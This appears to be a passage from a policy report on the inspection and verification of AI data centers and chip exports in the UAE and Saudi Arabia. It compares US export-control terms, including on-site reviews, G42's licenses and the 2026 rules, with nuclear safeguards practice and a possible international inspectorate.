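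The Guards also published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the Croatian technology outlet Bug's *Popravak podatkovnih centara u UAE-u i Bahreinu trajat će mjesecima*. The Guards told state media that the attacks were meant to find out how these sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. If that was their aim, a list of the sites' customers would have been useful to them.

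Iran hit these buildings without information from AI inspectors, so keeping their addresses secret would offer little protection. But an inspection file could contain much more than an address. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the operator sends inspectors a floor plan or rack map in advance, and the inspectors then take geotagged photographs and upload them to a US government database. For a campus within range of Iranian missiles, that database could show which halls to hit. Losing the illustrative campus would be expensive, since each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times.

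The IAEA's standard CSA offers a partial answer by letting a state keep particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, provided that inspectors can examine it there. Data center inspectors could likewise read the rack map on site, choose their sample and leave with only the result. Location checks based on signal delays could reveal even less, because they may only need to show a chip's general area.

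An agreement could also allow inspections to pause in wartime. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let either side suspend almost the entire inspection system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. But a host could abuse such a clause, and a long war might stop inspections just when chips were easiest to steal. After a strike, an operator could claim that fire had destroyed several thousand accelerators and then sell them. Baker foresaw that someone might report chips as melted down in peacetime but keep them, and proposed that inspectors watch the destruction. Inspectors could not do that during a missile attack and would have only the debris to examine afterward.

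The UAE's openness to the IAEA after the drone strike on Barakah is mildly encouraging for AI inspections. But an attacker could have learned little from an inspector of its reactors, whereas an inspector of a data center could reveal its customer list.

The strikes may also make data centers harder to inspect from a distance. Hindustan Times reports that Emirati officials have floated the idea of building data centers underground, which Wasil and colleagues list among the ways to hide them from satellites. A government could now build underground to protect a data center from strikes rather than to conceal it, and outsiders would find it harder to tell which was the reason without going inside.

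## What the two states have accepted so far in return for AI chips

The United States already sets conditions on some Gulf data centers, because it controls the sale of the chips inside them. In October 2023 it extended to both countries export restrictions that it had first aimed mainly at China, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). American officials had seen Chinese buyers getting around the rules through third countries. The terms on which the United States has since approved chip exports are the most direct evidence of what either state will accept at a data center.

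G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, and Humain, its Saudi state-owned counterpart, have received chips on condition that they meet American security and reporting requirements. It is unclear whether either has agreed to visits by American inspectors. Since July 2026, G42 has not needed a license.

| Terms | Who checks | What they see | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program for approved foreign data centers, October 2024 to November 2026 | US officials, including on site | Chip inventory, customer list, the operator's account of how it uses the chips | Companies that join, with assurances from their governments |
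| US-UAE framework, May 2025 | American and Emirati officials, who meet in a working group | Evidence of "security compliance" | Both governments |
| Licenses for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | US officials | Reports with undisclosed contents | The two companies |
| US rule on the UAE, July 2026 | A US export control officer in the UAE monitors trade | No inspection or audit right stated | Exporters and approved buyers |
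| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Chip suppliers | The data center's checks on its customers | Suppliers, and data centers through them |

### The program with on-site reviews

The most demanding published terms date from October 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, offered trusted foreign data centers a standing approval to import chips without a license for each shipment. Data centers in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia were eligible. The rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024), sets out what operators had to give in return.

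The application alone was intrusive. The operator had to list its current and potential customers unless a law or a similarly exceptional circumstance prevented it. It also had to describe its network, its physical security, its dealings with organizations on US sanctions lists, and how much computing each planned use would need. Officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then reviewed the application.

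An approved operator had to report twice a year. BIS could ask for the current chip inventory, the date and recipient of each delivery, a description of how the operator was using its computing power, and a list of customers. American officials could visit to check the records and whether the operator was keeping its promises. The visits were supposed to guard against misuse of the computing as well as diversion of the chips.

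The program resembled a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The customer list went further than anything in the nuclear agreements, but the operator itself described what the chips were doing, and the rule specified no technical test of that description.

Reviewers would also consider whether the host government had given Washington assurances about safe and secure use. Under the rule, the governments of interested companies would need to approach the Commerce and State departments. The Bureau of Industry and Security was less definite in its announcement, saying that the program "may include" such assurances. Either way, it was the company that had to provide access, and if it refused, it would probably lose a trade privilege.

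*The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the Biden administration assumed that foreign governments would accept procedural hurdles to get superior American technology. The 2024 program is good evidence of what Washington wanted on that assumption, but it would show Gulf consent only if an Emirati or Saudi company had joined, which is unconfirmed. The offer stayed open for two years, and in June 2026 the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still required an applicant to agree to "on-site reviews by U.S. Government officials".

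### What G42 offered

In October 2025 G42 was still waiting for its licenses. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that Washington had just approved chip exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States. G42 pitched its security systems as giving "verifiable assurance against diversion", so at least one Gulf company has used verification as a selling point.

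G42 calls its system the Regulated Technology Environment and describes it as a secure computing framework for American chips, developed under the guidance of both governments. The company says it eventually wants to build "verification and traceability" into the infrastructure. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* reports that the planned system would also give assurance about the "authorised application of AI workloads".

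That last promise is the most interesting because it concerns what the chips compute, where nuclear practice offers the least help. But G42 would be checking itself with tools it had helped design, and an outside inspector would need to test those tools before trusting them. The records could still make a later inspection much easier if G42 kept them in a form outsiders could verify.

G42 also said in November 2025 that the system had been "approved under" Commerce Department guidelines, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. This is the company's own claim. The State Department later acknowledged that the system was operating, but did not say that American officials had tested it.

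Microsoft also has an assurance agreement with G42, but it is not an independent inspector because it is both a supplier to G42 and an investor in it. Even if G42 gave Microsoft extensive access, that would be weak evidence of how it would treat an independent inspector.

### The 2025 framework and licenses

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI and semiconductors. Unlike the licenses that followed, it is an agreement between the two states. An American summary of a working group meeting on 26 March 2026 gives some idea of how the framework operates. According to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The phrase doesn't specify who has to demonstrate compliance or how.

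The department also said that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture," a military term for a display that several headquarters share. If American officials could see such a display, they might be able to track the chips continuously and need fewer visits. But four months earlier, in November, G42 had said that its license built on a common operating picture the two countries had already developed. Either G42 was using the phrase more loosely then, or the system was less advanced than the company implied.

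On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department licensed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS would monitor compliance.

Export licenses are normally confidential, so "monitor" could mean anything from reviewing spreadsheets in Washington to inspecting server racks in Abu Dhabi. Visits would not have been expensive, because inspectors could probably have detected the loss of 1% of the chips by checking about 300 at random.

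The conditions bind the two companies. Neither government promised in these licenses to admit anyone, but a state-backed company is very unlikely to accept foreign security requirements against its government's wishes. The Emirati government publicly welcomed the decision. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, called it a milestone in the partnership and credited "sustained engagement between both governments".

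Humain received the same number of chips as G42, and the Commerce Department described the conditions for both in the same words, though the confidential details may differ. The public terms of the two countries' first big AI chip approvals therefore don't reflect the large gap between their nuclear records. This counts against using the nuclear record to rank the two states, at least when the United States does the checking.

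### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) took the UAE off two American lists of export risks, one for chemical and biological weapons and the other for missiles. It also moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members qualify for the most generous exemptions from export licensing. The UAE is the first Arab country in the group, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

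The rule kept the license requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, but exempted these buyers:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud division, Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

State-owned companies do not count as government agencies, so they need a license unless BIS has approved them by name. Any company can apply for this approval. BIS considers the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

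The rule does not require anyone to admit inspectors or submit to an audit. It mentions records that exporters must keep when they use Strategic Trade Authorization, a separate exemption covering some military and other sensitive goods, but G42 and Core42 cannot receive goods under that exemption. The usual American bans on dangerous end uses and end users still apply to every buyer.

According to the rule, BIS also "maintains an Export Control Officer presence in the UAE" and works with Emirati authorities to stop smuggling. These officers are Commerce Department staff posted abroad, whose work includes visiting buyers to check on exported goods. The UAE has therefore accepted a resident American official concerned with where chips end up. The rule does not mention visits to data centers, and it is unclear whether an American official has ever inspected an AI data center in either country.

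For the exempted buyers, BIS gave up its simplest tool, license conditions. The conditions on G42's November 2025 license presumably still cover the chips it bought under that license, but a chip shipped in August 2026 needed no license. Unpublished commitments under the May 2025 framework may fill the gap, since BIS describes license-free access in the rule as consistent with that framework. Under the published terms alone, G42's obligations became lighter as its access to chips grew.

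Under the exemption for the armed forces, the UAE can now equip military data centers with American chips without a license. These are probably the data centers a government would most want to keep closed to inspectors. If an international agreement covered them, the UAE would have to grant access that its main supplier did not publicly demand.

Verification was only one reason for the UAE's new status. The rule also cites military cooperation, help during the war with Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It calls the UAE a "regional leader" in controlling strategic trade, although Eid found that the emirates apply their export controls inconsistently. G42 welcomed the decision and credited the country's work on "technology protection and compliance frameworks".

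### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 received approval for 270 days, according to Mondaq. The rule's introduction says that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again. The binding text says only that the approval will expire unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

Nobody outside the government seems to know what becoming a US company would involve. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control experts said they had never seen such language. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. Bloomberg reported in September that the company had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

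American ownership of G42 could expose far more data than a chip inspection would. US law enforcement officers with a warrant can obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise the core pitch" of G42's sovereign data centers, which is that their customers are not subject to American law. An inspector who read only serial numbers would undermine that pitch much less. If G42 becomes American, the UAE will have shown that it accepts very deep foreign access in return for chips. If G42 refuses, the reason may be pride or a wish to keep control, so a refusal would not show that the UAE objects to inspectors.

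The deadline also gives Washington another chance to ask for inspection visits. EnterpriseAM reports that the expiry date may be a checkpoint in case American technology reaches China, or a source of leverage in the wider economic relationship. The UAE has leverage too. It has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Microsoft and the private equity company Silver Lake own part of G42 and want it to keep receiving chips. A renewal with no new inspection terms would suggest that Washington cares more about those interests than about visits.

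### Checks on customers since November 2026

A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 abolished the program with on-site reviews, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule addresses a different problem, that a Chinese company barred from importing advanced chips can rent them in another country. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing controls this way.

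A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to consumers.

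To show that it did not know of a forbidden customer, the supplier must ask the data center how it checks its customers and who ultimately owns or controls them. If the data center will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers are expected to keep records of the answers, and chips already installed can require authorization if the operator takes on different customers. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

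These checks apply in both Gulf states. They also appear to apply to G42, because the approvals in the July rule do not override the part of the regulations to which BIS has since added the new control.

In practice, the chip seller does the checking. This is a much weaker check than an inspection, because the seller never has to enter the building and has a commercial reason not to press a good buyer too hard. But the seller does ask about the operator's own customers, which might be the subject an operator least wants to discuss with an inspector. If Gulf operators keep buying chips on these terms, they will have accepted some outside scrutiny of who uses their computers. The rule is too new for anyone to know how fully operators will answer the seller's questions.

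### What remains for Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia did not receive a rule like the UAE's July rule. It belongs to Country Group D:4, one of the groups for which the November rule restored license requirements, according to Morrison Foerster. Humain's 2025 approval covered up to 35,000 chips, so a larger Saudi data center would need another license. BIS can ask for reports, security measures or visits with each new application.

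Saudi data centers may therefore be more open to American checks than G42's are, even though the UAE has accepted more nuclear inspection than Saudi Arabia. This difference has little to do with Saudi attitudes, because the kingdom would presumably welcome the UAE's status if Washington offered it, and would then face fewer checks too.

The Saudi chip terms share one feature with the nuclear agreement of July 2026. Both let the United States track what it supplied but give it no general right to inspect sites across the country. The extra nuclear inspections apply only at covered sites, and the chip license conditions apply only to American technology. A Saudi data center that used only Chinese chips could therefore be outside the American terms. Saudi Arabia's conduct in both fields suggests that it might accept inspections tied to particular imports, though the evidence is only one nuclear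 agreement and one chip license.

### American officials and international inspectors

Accepting checks by the United States is a much smaller step than accepting an international inspectorate. The United States has military bases in the region, and American companies run some of the data centers, so US officials would learn relatively little new. The United States also has its own reasons to withhold the information from Iran and China, while an international body might employ inspectors from either country. A Gulf government would probably insist on the right to object to individual inspectors, as it can with the IAEA.

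An international agreement would also change the purpose of the checks. The American terms are mainly meant to keep chips and computing away from China and other restricted countries, which the UAE and Saudi Arabia can support without giving up any AI work of their own. Such an agreement, by contrast, might limit the models the two states could train. Accepting the American terms does not show that either state would let inspectors enforce that limit.

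The Emirati statements about these sales concern cooperation with the United States, so they do not establish the UAE's position on international AI inspections. It is unclear whether either government has taken a position on such inspections.

Washington might also object to international inspections before Abu Dhabi or Riyadh did. One condition that the 2024 program could impose was a ban on access by people working for "countries of concern". If the confidential licenses contain a similar ban, a Gulf operator that admitted a Chinese inspector might be breaking its promises to the United States. A lawyer could argue that the inspector worked for the international body and not for China, but few operators would risk their chip supply on that argument. An international inspectorate would therefore probably need American consent to enter these data centers, even if both Gulf governments agreed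 to let it in.
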